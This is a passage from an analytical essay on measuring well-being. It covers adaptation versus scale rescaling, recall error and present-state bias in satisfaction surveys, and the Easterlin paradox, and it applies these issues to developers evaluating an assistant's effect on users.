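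Nussbaum gives people's desires a limited role in justifying her list, and she rejects the view, which she calls platonism, that desires have no bearing on what is good. She counts it in the list's favour that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not return to their old way of life. This is a comparative judgment, and if such judgments can support a list of objective goods, they should also be able to count against one.

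### Who would choose the list

Someone has to decide which conditions count. Nussbaum argues for her own list on philosophical grounds, but she says Sen has never been willing to endorse a definite one. Sen accepts that functionings are too different to measure in a common unit, so someone also has to decide how much weight each one gets. An aid agency that gave health twice the weight of schooling would choose different families to help from one that did the reverse, and no medical test or school record could show which weighting was right.

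Letting the people affected choose the list brings the original problem back, even though it seems fairer. Robeyns warns that a group raised to have low aspirations may leave off whatever it has learned to think unattainable. Experts have blind spots too, and a company that writes the list for its own product has an interest in the result. Khader responds by keeping to basic flourishing, on which people from different cultures agree more. The case for letting objective conditions overrule a satisfaction score is therefore strong when people are starving or dying of treatable diseases, but much weaker when a feed's users disagree with its designers about whether an evening of videos was a waste of time.

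Khader also wants outsiders to talk to people before concluding that they have adapted. An aid worker who suspects that a person's preference is adaptive would first find out how it affects her life and what she gets from it, and only then look with her for a way to change things. Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township.

A company can't hold such conversations with millions of users. For large datasets, Robeyns suggests checking whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did. This can show where people have probably adapted, but a developer still won't always know how to correct those people's answers.

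## Whether people adapt or change how they use the scale, and what they remember

After a big change in people's lives, such as an injury or a move to a richer country, their satisfaction scores often drift back towards the old level. Their feelings may have drifted back too, which is hedonic adaptation. Or they may still feel better or worse than before but mean something different by a score of 7, which is rescaling. Suppose users' satisfaction rises for a month after they get a new assistant and then falls back to its old level. The benefit has gone if they have adapted, but if they have rescaled, they still have it and their scores no longer show it.

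Asking a user to compare her life now with her life before the assistant may reveal a benefit that her ratings don't show because she has changed how she uses the scale. The accuracy of her comparison depends on how well she remembers her earlier life.

### Why the scores can't settle it

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, set out the two explanations as models. Write c for a person's circumstances, a for her aspirations, h for her latent well-being (how well off she actually feels) and f, as before, for her rule for turning it into a number. In the adaptation model, her life-satisfaction score is

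LS = f(h(c, a))

and in the rescaling model it is

LS = f(h(c), a)

In the adaptation model, how a person feels depends partly on her aspirations, so if her aspirations rise as fast as her income, she feels no better off. In the rescaling model, the extra income does make her feel better, but her higher aspirations lead her to give the same feeling a lower score.

Suppose her circumstances improve from 6 to 8 while her aspirations rise from 0 to 2. If she has adapted, her feeling is c − a, so she feels and reports 6 in both years. If she has rescaled, her feeling rises from 6 to 8, but she now subtracts 2 points when she reports it, so she still reports 6.

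Asking her today how satisfied she was last year doesn't show which model is right either. If she has rescaled, she remembers last year's feeling of 6 but reports it as a 4 on today's stricter scale. If she has adapted, she may judge last year's circumstances by this year's aspirations, like the woman with the new water pipe, which also gives 6 − 2 = 4. The economist Richard Easterlin used this second account to explain why people rate their past so low. According to Prati and Senik, no study has definitively separated adaptation from rescaling, and both may happen at once.

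In this example, she says that life is better than last year whichever model is true. If welfare means having a life that is good by her current standards, her answer is right in both cases. If welfare is a feeling, her answer is right only if she has rescaled, because if she has adapted, she feels the same as she did last year and the flat scores are correct.

Prati and Senik let the scale move in two ways:

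LS = (h − k)/d

Here k is how far the bottom of the scale has risen, and d is how much the scale has stretched. At the start, k is 0 and d is 1. If a woman's ideas of the worst and the best possible life both improve by 2 points, then k = 2, and a feeling she would once have scored as 8 becomes a 6. If only her idea of the best possible life improves, making the scale a tenth longer, then d = 1.1 and the 8 becomes a 7.3. Her score falls in both cases although she feels the same.

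### How fully people adapt

The best-known evidence for adaptation is a small 1978 study, *Lottery winners and accident victims*. The psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the 22 who hadn't won, and took less pleasure in everyday things such as receiving a compliment.

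Brickman's team found that the accident victims were significantly less happy than the comparison group, as Prati and Senik point out. The victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 4 for the lottery winners, according to HuffPost's *A Classic Psychology Study*. Yet textbooks often cite the study as proof that people get over almost anything. Lumen Learning's *Happiness and Flow*, for instance, cites it to support the idea that dramatic events have little lasting effect on happiness. The confusion may have started because, right after reporting the victims' lower happiness, Brickman's team remarked that the victims were still above the midpoint of the scale and less unhappy than one might have expected.

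The result for the winners is also weak. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two groups of 22 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 points. Even a twelvefold rise in income typically goes with only about half a point on a scale of this length, so the study could easily have missed the benefit of a large prize. Nobody had measured these people's happiness before the prize or the accident, either.

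Studies that follow the same people for years are more reliable. Prati and Senik cite work by Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who found that people who became disabled adapted only partially. HM Treasury reports that unemployed people stay dissatisfied, which also counts against full adaptation. Income may be different, since at least one study has found that life satisfaction adapts completely to a change in income within four years. Replication Index concludes that people adapt to some changes but not all. It says gains fade because aspirations rise and because emotions are strongest while circumstances are changing. For example, a new house may thrill someone in the first month but not later.

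But even when the same people's satisfaction scores recover, the recovery might partly reflect a change in how they use the scale. Odermatt and Stutzer, whom Prati and Senik cite, looked for this rescaling in a German panel by comparing people's scores with what they later recalled. They concluded that rescaling could not fully explain how satisfaction changes after major life events.

Prati and Senik found signs of rescaling in the same panel. They used people's recollections to correct the changes in their scores for movements of the scale. Events such as a marriage or the loss of a job explained about 1% of the variation in the uncorrected changes, and 1.5 to 2 times as much in the corrected ones. This suggests that when an event makes people feel better or worse, their scale moves in the same direction, so their scores understate the change in feeling. But the evidence isn't decisive,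 because people who infer their past feelings from events would produce the same result even if their scales had never moved. In a separate American survey, most people also said that what they meant by 0 and by 10 had changed somewhat.

### Tongans who won the right to move

In 2002, New Zealand began to let up to 250 more people a year settle there from Tonga, where incomes are about a fifth as high. It chose applicants by lottery, and about one in ten won. In *Miserable Migrants?*, Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012) interviewed winners who had moved and applicants who had lost, first about a year after the move and again nearly three years later. Because the lottery was random, the losers' lives show fairly well what the migrants' lives would have been like if they had stayed. For some questions, the migrants also reported where they had stood when they last lived in Tonga.

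| Measure, about four years after moving | Migrants compared with lottery losers | Migrants' present compared with their own recollection |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | About 300% higher | Not asked |
| Happiness (1 to 5) | 0.8 lower | Not asked |
| Four other mental health questions (4 to 20) | About 3 higher | Not asked |
| Whether income meets everyday needs (1 to 4) | At least 0.2 higher | Not asked |
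| Ladder from the poorest people to the rich (1 to 10) | No difference | Men 0.75 higher, women 0.67 higher |
| Ladder of respect (1 to 10) | 0.9 lower | Men 0.67 higher, women no change |

A researcher would have concluded that moving made these people miserable if the only question had been about happiness, but that it did them a lot of good if the only questions had been whether they felt calm, cheerful, nervous or downhearted.

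Rescaling easily explains the flat result on the ladder from poor to rich. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants, and their earnings had put them at the 73rd percentile in Tonga. In New Zealand they started as farmhands, cleaners and labourers on three quarters of the typical wage. People place themselves on the ladder between the poorest and the rich, and the rich people the migrants now saw around them were much richer than those in Tonga, so their income could quadruple without them choosing a higher rung.

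The fall in happiness is harder to explain this way. The question asked how much of the past month they had been happy, and the meaning of "most of the time" doesn't obviously change with the neighbours' income. After one year they had been no less happy than the lottery losers, so the fall came later. The fall may well be real, even though their mental health improved in other ways.

Stillman and colleagues suggest a different reason why the migrants said they had risen on the ladder. Looking back from New Zealand, the migrants may have lowered their rating of their old position in Tonga rather than raised their rating of their current one. Stillman and colleagues warn that recollections may be a poor guide to real change when people's frame of reference has shifted. Someone who believes in rescaling would instead argue that this shift is why the old scores can't be used and the recollections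 can.

Neither position fits all the results. The migrants' incomes had risen enormously, and their recollections at least show a gain in material welfare, so on this measure the recollections are closer to the facts than the comparison with the lottery losers. Their recollections about respect are harder to believe. Men said people respected them more in New Zealand than in Tonga, although many of the migrants had gone from teaching or nursing to farm work.

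### Re-rating the past on today's scale

Health researchers have a procedure for detecting rescaling, which they call the then-test. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of patients who had surgery for a brain tumour, followed the usual steps:

1. Patients rate their health before treatment.
2. Six months later, they rate it again.
3. Straight afterwards, they re-rate how they were before treatment, as they see it now. In this study, a nurse stressed that they shouldn't try to remember and copy their old answers.

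The re-rating minus the original rating measures the rescaling. Patients give the re-rating and the later rating on the same day by the same standard, so subtracting the re-rating from the later rating gives the change in health.

Patients who re-rate their earlier health may misremember it. *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients* tried to measure this error separately. On a health index where 1 is full health, 550 injured patients averaged 0.482 at first and 0.735 later. When they re-rated their earlier health, the average was 0.419, so by their own later standards they had improved by about 0.32 rather than 0.25. They also took a recall test, which asks for the original answer instead of a new judgment, and averaged 0.462. Poor recall could therefore account for 0.020 of the 0.063 gap between the original rating and the re-rating, or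 about a third. The remaining 0.043 looks more like a change of standards.

Spinal cord injuries are a good test because patients' circumstances change suddenly and, in most cases, permanently. *Changes in life satisfaction in persons with spinal cord injury* (van Leeuwen, Post and colleagues, 2012) followed Dutch patients from the start of rehabilitation until five years after they left it. The patients rated their present life from 1 to 6 and compared it with their life before the injury on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 means about the same. At the first and last interviews, they also rated their life before the injury from 1 to 6. The table gives the median answers for three groups.

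| Group | Life now, first and last interview | Life now against before the injury | Life before the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low satisfaction (38 people) | 2, then 4 | 1, then 1 | 6, then 6 |
| Recovery (34 people) | 2, then 5 | 1, then 3.5 | 6, then 5 |
| High satisfaction (24 people) | 5, then 5 | 4, then 5.5 | 6, then 5 |

van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that the recovery group had adapted. Its members rated their lives more highly and also felt closer to how they had been before, while the fall in their ratings of the old life was not statistically significant. They think both other groups had rescaled. In the low group, the ratings rose but the comparison hardly moved. In the high group, the ratings stayed level while the comparison improved, and 15 of the 24 ended up saying that life was better than before the injury.

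These labels are too simple. The share of the recovery group who called their old life "very satisfying" fell from 62% to 32%, so some of its members probably rescaled too. The low group may have improved without rescaling. A man whose life has gone from dreadful to bearable can truthfully say both times that it is much worse than when he could walk. The researchers also sorted people partly by how their ratings and comparisons changed over time, and left out 49 who didn't fit the three patterns, so the groups were bound to look distinct.

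Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, used a cleverer method to separate memory from rescaling. They asked 44 patients with spinal cord injuries to rate their health by marking a line from death to perfect health. They also asked how many years of life the patients would give up to be in perfect health, which is called a time trade-off. A patient with 20 years left who would accept 15 healthy ones instead scores 15/20, or 0.75. It is hard to see how patients could change what they mean by a year, as they easily can with a point on a line.

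Shortly before leaving rehabilitation, patients had rated their health at 0.67 on the line. Months later, they rated that earlier state at 0.59. With the time trade-off, they had scored it at 0.62 at the time and 0.61 later. If bad memory had caused the gap on the line, it should have affected both methods.

Re-rating also made the two methods agree more closely. Patients' original marks on the line suggest that they got no better after leaving, going from 0.67 to 0.65. Starting from the re-rated 0.59 gives a gain of 0.06, close to the rise from 0.62 to 0.69 in the time trade-off. But neither gain was statistically significant, and 44 people are too few to be confident about differences of this size. Individuals recalled both kinds of answer about equally well, with only 41% coming within 0.1 of their original answer on the line and 45% on the trade-off. The errors on the trade-off went in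 both directions and roughly cancelled out, whereas on the line patients were over four times as likely to rate their earlier health too low as too high.

Other studies look for rescaling without relying on memory, by checking whether a person's answers to different questions keep the same relation to each other over time. Schwartz, Stucky and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of life and adaptation in people with spinal cord injury*, found that this relation changed between one and five years after the injury. After allowing for this change, they found a small real improvement in patients' physical quality of life, although patients' ability to move and think was stable. There may be much less rescaling in the first months. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the international spinal cord injury quality of life*, which followed 218 Swiss patients from one month after the injury until they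 left hospital, found that the meaning of their ratings shifted only for physical health, and not for life as a whole.

As Prati and Senik note, this method can't distinguish people who now rate more strictly or leniently from people who now care about different things. A runner who has taken up painting since her injury may give her life the same 8 as before because painting now matters to her as much as running did. Health researchers call both kinds of change "response shift" and disagree about whether to correct for it. Some treat any change of standards as measurement error. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think it can be a healthy way of coming to terms with an injury, and interviews give them some support. In one study covered by *Response shifting*, a synthesis of such interviews, patients whose standards had hardly changed felt stuck and spoke mostly of what they had lost.

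A developer who corrected for every change in people's standards would therefore risk removing a real benefit. If an assistant helps an injured man find things he can still enjoy, the change in his standards may be part of that benefit. But the assistant may instead have persuaded him to expect less, and the then-test would give the same result in both cases.

### What people remember of their own happiness

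In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Prati and Senik also studied how well people remember their satisfaction, using surveys of more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. On average, people understated how happy they had been and overstated how much their lives had improved. But happy people exaggerated their improvement, while unhappy people exaggerated their decline.

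In the German survey, people rated their lives every year from 2006 to 2016. Then 11,056 of them chose which of nine line graphs best showed how their satisfaction had changed over the decade. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, the choices generally reflected the old answers, so people did remember something of how satisfied they had been. But people who were satisfied in 2016 tended to pick a line that rose steadily, while dissatisfied people tended to pick one with dips.

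The British figures show how strongly the present affects people's comparisons with the past. *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used answers from 20,269 people in the same British panel that Kaiser and Prati analysed. Fewer than half of people's comparisons with the year before matched the change in their scores. People reported improvements that didn't appear in their scores about 17% of the time, and declines that didn't appear about 8% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a typical respondent whose score was the same in both years.

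| Score in both years (out of 7) | "More satisfied" | "About the same" | "Less satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 61.5% | 4.5% |

A coarse scale could explain why people with unchanged scores sometimes report a change, but not why those changes are nearly always gains for people at 6 and losses for people at 3. Higher incomes don't explain this pattern either, because people who overstated their improvement had not had larger raises than the rest.

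The belief that life has got better is widespread. Busseri (2022) examined national averages from 137 countries and found that people tended to rate their past below their present.

In 2020 and 2022, Prati and Senik treated these gaps as failures of memory, which assumes that people kept using the scale in the same way. In 2026 they treated such gaps mainly as changes in how people used the scale, with a small allowance for memory. Both readings are consistent with the data, so the size of that allowance matters a great deal.

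To estimate it, they asked 1,647 Americans to place themselves on the Cantril ladder in January 2024, and two weeks later asked them where they had stood at the time of the first survey. Few people's idea of the best possible life changes in two weeks, so any consistent gap should come from memory. On average, people recalled standing 0.12 rungs lower than they had said at the time (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17). An earlier study by Farid Anvari had found almost the same error in Western countries, 0.13, but an error of about 0.45 in his South African sample of 293 people.

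Prati and Senik then assume that the average error stays at 0.12 however far back people look. Memory gets less accurate with time, but in their view the extra errors go in both directions and cancel out. They tested this on income, where the scale can't change because a bracket in pounds means the same every year. When 557 people in Britain recalled their bracket from one and two years earlier, the average error was about the same for both. This gives the assumption some support, but people can check their past income on an old payslip, and they have no similar record of how satisfied they were.

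Other studies have found much larger errors. *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life* compared about 125 women's original answers with what they later recalled, on scales of 0 to 100. The women remembered their earlier state as significantly worse on seven of ten measures. Their original scores for the ability to work and carry out daily activities averaged 72, but the scores they recalled averaged 41. For overall quality of life, the recalled average of 56 was not significantly different from the original 53. Some of the large gaps may reflect a change in how the women used the scale, which this study can't separate from memory error. The problem isn't limited to patients. In *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, people rated working from home in June 2020 and, five months later, recalled almost all of their scores as lower than they had been.

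An error of 0.12 matters because the benefits that developers hope to detect are often no larger. Suppose American users rate their lives at 7.0 today and recall them as 6.6 before they had an assistant. Faulty recall could account for nearly a third of that 0.4-point gain. If South African users gave the same answers, faulty recall could account for the whole gain.

### When the present stands in for the past

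Medical researchers use the term "present-state bias" for the influence of people's current state on their comparisons. *The challenges inherent with anchor-based approaches to the interpretation of important change* (2023) describes this bias as a consistent fault in answers to anchor questions.

*Effect of present state bias on minimal important change estimates* (2024) gives a simple model of it. Let θ₁ be how someone was, θ₂ how she is now, and M the group's average at the start. The change she perceives is

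q(θ₂ − M) + (1 − q)(θ₂ − θ₁)

where q runs from 0, for perfect memory, to 1, for someone who remembers nothing about her own past and guesses. The guesses differ, but the model assumes that they average out at M.

Suppose q = 0.4 and a group averaged 6 at the start. Anna was at 8 and still is, so she perceives a change of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = +0.8. Ben was at 4 and still is, so he perceives a change of −0.8. Neither has changed, but Anna, who is happy, says "better" and Ben, who is unhappy, says "worse", as in the British survey.

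This could badly mislead a developer who validates a welfare objective against people's comparisons. Suppose well-being now and a year ago have the same spread and correlate at 0.6. A score that measures only how people feel today would then correlate at 0.45 with their true change. If people judge their own change with q = 0.4, the same score correlates at 0.80 with what they say. The developer might report a very successful validation even though the two measures share only today's mood.

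With these numbers, people's answers would also be uncorrelated with how they felt at the start. Devji and colleagues tell researchers to look for this warning sign, and a developer who recorded a starting score can check for it in a few minutes.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers used their model to measure how much the bias distorts estimates of the smallest change that matters to patients. They simulated 3,240 samples of 2,000 patients each, with the average q in a sample ranging from 0 to 1. Because they simulated the data, they knew the true value in advance. It averaged about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 30.

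The bias had little effect on the average results of the most common methods, but these had other faults. For example, averaging the score changes of patients who answered "a little better" gave a threshold that was 0.9 points too high even when the simulated patients remembered perfectly. Some more advanced methods gave the wrong threshold when the bias was strong, because they assumed that patients give their past and present states equal weight. When the researchers instead estimated each weight from the data, these methods gave the right threshold however strong the bias was.

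Real patients may not behave like simulated ones. The model assumes that people who can't remember their past are as likely to guess too high as too low. Prati and Senik's surveys suggest that they more often guess too low, and the statistical correction wouldn't remove that bias.

### What reduces the error

A control group helps more than any change to the question. If people with and without an assistant all remember the past as 0.12 points worse than it was, subtracting one group's average answer from the other's removes the error. It also removes present-state bias of the kind in the model. Anna and Ben are both wrong about themselves, but their errors cancel, and in a large randomised trial the difference between the groups' average answers is the true effect. This works only if people say *how much* better or worse off they are, because answers of only "better" or "worse" don't record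 the amounts that have to cancel. It also works only if the assistant doesn't change how its users remember the past.

A developer who needs to know whether a particular person is better off can't rely on errors cancelling out. Asking sooner should help. According to *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, people recall short, recent periods by thinking of specific events, but use general beliefs about themselves when asked about a whole year. A woman who thinks of herself as cheerful may then report a cheerful year. But the two-week study still found an average error, so a short interval makes answers less scattered but not necessarily right.

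Scharbert et al. (2025) found that the best or worst part of a period, and its end, can have too much influence on how happy people think they were. The amount of influence depended on whether the researchers asked about well-being in general or about specific moments, so a developer who changes the question between two surveys could measure a difference in well-being that doesn't exist. An assistant that ends every conversation warmly might also lead people to remember the conversations as better than they were.

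Collecting answers at the time avoids the problem of recall. Researchers can prompt people at random moments, as Killingsworth did, or ask them to go through the previous day episode by episode, a method that *Construction and validation of a measure of integrative well-being in seven languages* describes. But people still have to rate their feelings on a scale, and they may use it differently in June than in January. So it is worth asking people at the end, as the trauma researchers did, both to recall their old answer and to re-rate their old state. Where possible, some questions should use units that keep their meaning, such as hours of sleep or years of life.

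A company should also measure recall error among its own users by asking a sample of them the same question twice, two weeks apart. A correction that Prati and Senik estimated from data on Americans would have removed only about a quarter of the error in Anvari's South African sample.

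## Whether people became better off while average scores stayed flat

At any one time, richer people report more satisfaction with their lives than poorer people, as do people in richer countries compared with those in poorer ones. Yet in many countries average satisfaction has barely risen over decades of large income growth. This is the Easterlin paradox, which Richard Easterlin described in 1974 using American surveys.

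People may have adapted to higher incomes, or they may feel better than their grandparents did but use the scale more strictly. Or average satisfaction may have risen without showing up in the surveys.

### Whether the averages are flat

Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, stress that the paradox concerns long-run trends. In the short run, happiness and income rise and fall together. American happiness dropped to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–09, then improved as the economy recovered. Happiness can also change over the long run without contradicting the paradox. Some countries have become happier over several decades and others less happy, but countries whose economies grew faster did not see larger gains in happiness.

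To test this, Easterlin and O'Connor estimated the yearly trend in happiness and in GDP per person for each country, then checked whether happiness rose more in countries that grew faster. They used 54 countries with an average of 28 years of data from the World and European Values Surveys, and 96 countries with an average of 14 years of Gallup polls. An extra percentage point of annual growth would take 1,000 years to raise average happiness by one point in the first group and 500 years in the second, and neither link was statistically significant.

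These figures make the link between growth and happiness sound weaker than it is. An extra percentage point of growth takes about 70 years to double a country's income, so the estimates amount to 0.07 and 0.14 points of happiness per doubling. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) puts the effect of doubling income at about 0.3 points, so growth seems to bring between a quarter and a half of the expected gain. Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate, one point in 100 years, would mean 0.7 points per doubling, which is more than expected.

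Whether researchers find a link between economic growth and happiness depends on which countries they include. When communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, incomes fell sharply and then recovered, and in many of these countries the happiness surveys began only after incomes had fallen. Including these countries makes the link positive and significant. Easterlin and O'Connor leave them out because their data show a recovery rather than a trend. They add that happiness in these countries rose by about 0.135 points a year regardless of growth rate. Their argument is reasonable, but the result also depends on other choices. When they accepted Gallup series of 10 years instead of 12, they found a significant positive link even without the former communist countries.

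The best-known critics, Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), analysed surveys from more countries in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* and found a clear positive link between GDP and average well-being. Their case rests partly on changes in the survey questions. Suppose average satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.5, and then a new wording leads everyone to answer half a point lower. The next survey gives 6.0 again, so a researcher who ignores the new wording will see no progress.

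This matters for Japan, long a leading example of the paradox, because its main survey has changed its life-satisfaction question several times since 1958. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, Stevenson and Wolfers accounted for the changes in wording and for unemployment, and found that happiness rose significantly with GDP between 1958 and 2007. Their method uses only the changes in reported satisfaction that occurred while the wording stayed the same. This avoids mistaking a new wording for a fall in satisfaction, but it also splits fifty years into shorter periods, where booms and recessions affect the result more.

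O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, agrees that researchers should adjust for such changes or discard the affected surveys. In some rounds of the World Values Survey, for example, interviewers asked about people's finances just before asking about their lives. But he argues that most critics have tested something other than long-run trends, or have looked at one country at a time, where happiness and GDP can both rise without either causing the other.

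Researchers also disagree about whether income raises happiness in poor countries. Oparina and colleagues find that it does, whether or not they control for social conditions such as health and social support. In rich countries, they find no significant effect of income once they control for those conditions. O'Connor replies that methods based on year-to-year data mostly capture short-run movements. In the long-run data, the link between income and happiness was no stronger in 71 less-developed countries than in developed ones. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell.

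The evidence favours a modest version of the paradox, in which growth has raised average scores less than differences between rich and poor would suggest. Besides adaptation and rescaling, a possible reason is that people judge their income by what others earn, so a raise for everyone leaves no one further ahead. Growth may also bring pollution, congestion and weaker social ties that cancel its benefits, in which case scores are flat because life hasn't improved overall.

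### People say their lives have improved

Easterlin also found it puzzling that people in almost every country and age group rated their past lives below their present ones, even though average scores had not risen.

In American surveys that Prati and Senik assembled from archives, interviewers repeatedly asked people where they stood on the Cantril ladder and where they had stood five years before. In every survey, people placed themselves higher than they remembered having been, by about 0.74 points on average. Nine such five-year improvements in a row would add up to almost 7 points on a 10-point ladder, but the average score rose by only about half a point between 1959 and 2008.

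Even that half point is doubtful, because the gains came around the times when one survey series replaced another, and Prati and Senik found no clear trend within any series. Allowing for survey changes therefore flattened America's rising trend, although it had made Japan's flat trend rise.

### Deriving a corrected trend

Prati and Senik's correction uses these remembered scores to estimate how far the scale has moved. Americans gave an average score of 6.58 in 1959. In 1964 they gave 6.81, but remembered being at 5.92 five years earlier. Americans tend to recall their old scores as 0.12 points too low even after two weeks, so Prati and Senik raise the remembered score to 6.04. If people's memories are otherwise right, Americans had become stricter by 1964, because they would have rated a life at 6.04 that Americans in 1959 rated at 6.58.

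By the earlier formula, in which h is how people feel, k the rise in the bottom of the scale and d its stretch, the present score is

LS₂ = (h₂ − k)/d

People report their remembered score, R, on the same day and on the same scale, but it refers to their earlier feeling, h₁, and contains the recall error m:

R = (h₁ − k)/d − m

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes k:

LS₂ − R = (h₂ − h₁)/d + m

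which gives

h₂ = h₁ + d(LS₂ − R − m)

The value of d is still unknown, so Prati and Senik work out two extreme cases. In the first, the whole scale shifts up or down without stretching, so d = 1. Measured on the 1959 scale, the average feeling in 1964 is the new score plus the amount by which the scale has risen:

6.81 + (6.58 − 5.92 − 0.12) = 7.35

In the second case, the bottom stays where it was and the rest of the scale stretches, so k = 0. Dividing the equation for the present score by the one for the remembered score gives h₂/h₁ = LS₂/(R + m), and therefore

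h₂ = 6.81 × 6.58/(5.92 + 0.12) = 7.42

The raw scores rose by 0.23 points, but the corrected scores rose by 0.77 or 0.84. Repeating the calculation for each five-year period gives a corrected trend.

In Prati and Senik's discussion paper, the formula for a shifting scale has a plus sign before the recall term, but the paper's results, its formula for a stretching scale and their 2024 slides all require a minus. Using the formula as printed would add the recall error instead of removing it, which would overstate the American gain by 0.24 points at each step and by more than 2 points by 2008.

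### What the correction finds

The table compares raw and corrected averages. The corrected figures use the scale of a base year, which is 1959 for the United States, 2022 for Germany, 2016 for France and 2018 for Ukraine.

| Country and period | Raw average | Corrected, shifting scale | Corrected, stretching scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 to 7.11 | 6.59 to 12.68 | 6.59 to 17.21 |
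| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 2.66 | 4.66 to 3.26 |

American well-being roughly doubled if the scale shifted, and rose about 2.5-fold if it stretched, while GDP per person rose about 2.7-fold. The well-being multiples are meaningful only if 0 on the 1959 ladder stands for no well-being, which nobody has shown, so the gains of 6 and 11 points are easier to interpret.

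Both gains are hard to believe in full. If the scale only shifted, the worst life Americans could imagine in 2004–08 would have scored 5.6 on the 1959 scale, nearly as high as the average life then. In Prati and Senik's 2024 survey, only 9% of Americans said their ideas of both the best and the worst possible life had risen over five years, as a shift implies. About 42% said their idea of the best life had risen, which fits stretching better.

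The corrected gains are also much larger than comparisons between countries would suggest. In Oparina and colleagues' simplest comparison, the rise in American GDP would go with about 0.6 points more well-being. The raw scores rose by about that much, and the corrected ones by ten times as much or more. A supporter of rescaling could reply that people in rich countries also use the scale more strictly, so comparing countries hides part of the benefit of being rich. That may be true, but to explain the gap, the comparison would have to hide nearly all of the benefit.

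The 1998 survey matters more than the others. Prati and Senik's data table lists its averages as 7.10 for the present and 5.70 for the past, but gives the difference as 0.40 instead of 1.40. Their results depend on the 1.40 figure. If 0.40 is right, the gain on a shifting scale falls from about 6 points to 5.

The correction doesn't always raise the scores. In Germany, average satisfaction rose slightly in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Two years later, people remembered 2020 as much worse than the years before it. Anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide during the pandemic, so these memories are more plausible than the scores people gave at the time.

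The French result is weaker because the whole decline in the table comes from the 0.12-point allowance for faulty recall. In 2020, French people rated both the present and the previous year, as they remembered it, at 6.72. Still, 2020 was the only year from 2016 to 2023 in which they did not report an improvement.

In Ukraine, the average score was almost the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when people in 2023 rated their lives as they remembered them five years earlier, the average was 6.56, nearly two points above their current rating. Leaving out the American figure for recall error changes this drop by only about a tenth of a point. If the corrected trend is right, people's idea of a good life had shrunk so much that their average score stayed almost the same despite the war.

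### Kaiser's earlier method

Prati and Senik built on Kaiser's *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* (2022), which requires people to remember less. Kaiser used the British panel's question about whether people were more or less satisfied than a year before. If someone correctly says she is more satisfied but her score hasn't changed, she has become stricter in her scoring. Across many people, such answers show which events make people score more strictly or more leniently.

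Like Prati and Senik, Kaiser found that events usually move people's feelings and their scales in the same direction. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people used the scale. But the changes in scale use were generally too small to reverse the sign of a result or alter its statistical significance.

Small changes could still add up over decades. In the American data, the shifting-scale correction implies that the scale rose by about 0.12 points a year, too little to notice from one survey to the next. Kaiser's question can't show whether that happened, because people who answer "more satisfied" don't give the number of points. Prati and Senik asked for remembered scores to estimate the size of the change, which makes their results depend more on how accurately people remember.

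### How much of the rise could be memory

On a shifting scale, the corrected gain can also be written as

h₂ − h₁ = LS₂ − R − m

The score that people gave in the earlier survey has dropped out of the calculation. After the starting point, the corrected trend is a running total of how much better people said life was than five years before, less an allowance for faulty recall. The errors in these retrospective comparisons therefore carry over into the trend.

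Suppose nothing changes in a country for 45 years. Everyone gives a score of 6.5 in every survey, but people always believe that life has been improving and remember the past as 5.8. The correction would remove 0.12 of the 0.7-point gap and count the other 0.58 as real progress. After nine steps, it would show a gain of more than 5 points, although nobody had become better off.

The American gaps averaged 0.80 points per step, so an average recall error of that size would erase the corrected gain. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.60, and the trend still rose. With an error of 0.60, the gain on a shifting scale would be about 1.8 points instead of 6. The conclusion that well-being increased therefore holds even if the recall error is fairly large, but the claim that it doubled does not.

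It is uncertain whether the error could be that large, because the estimate of 0.12 covers only two weeks, too short a time for anyone to think that life in general has improved. If people underrate the past because they believe in progress, the error may appear only when they look back over years. Prati and Senik's check on remembered incomes doesn't settle this, because it covered periods of only one and two years.

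Americans also reported on two dates, two weeks apart, how satisfied they had been five years before. The averages were almost identical, but this does not show that the recollections were accurate, because someone who always underrates the past would do so both times.

The German memories give some evidence against a simple version of the objection. In 2022, people recalled their past satisfaction as lower than they had reported at the time, by 0.45 points for 2017, 0.30 for 2018, 0.44 for 2019 and 1.11 for 2020. An error that grew steadily with time would have been largest for 2017. The Ukrainian answers also rule out a habit of always rating the past below the present. But both results could arise if people infer how they must have felt from what they know of events, since they know that lockdowns and wars are bad.

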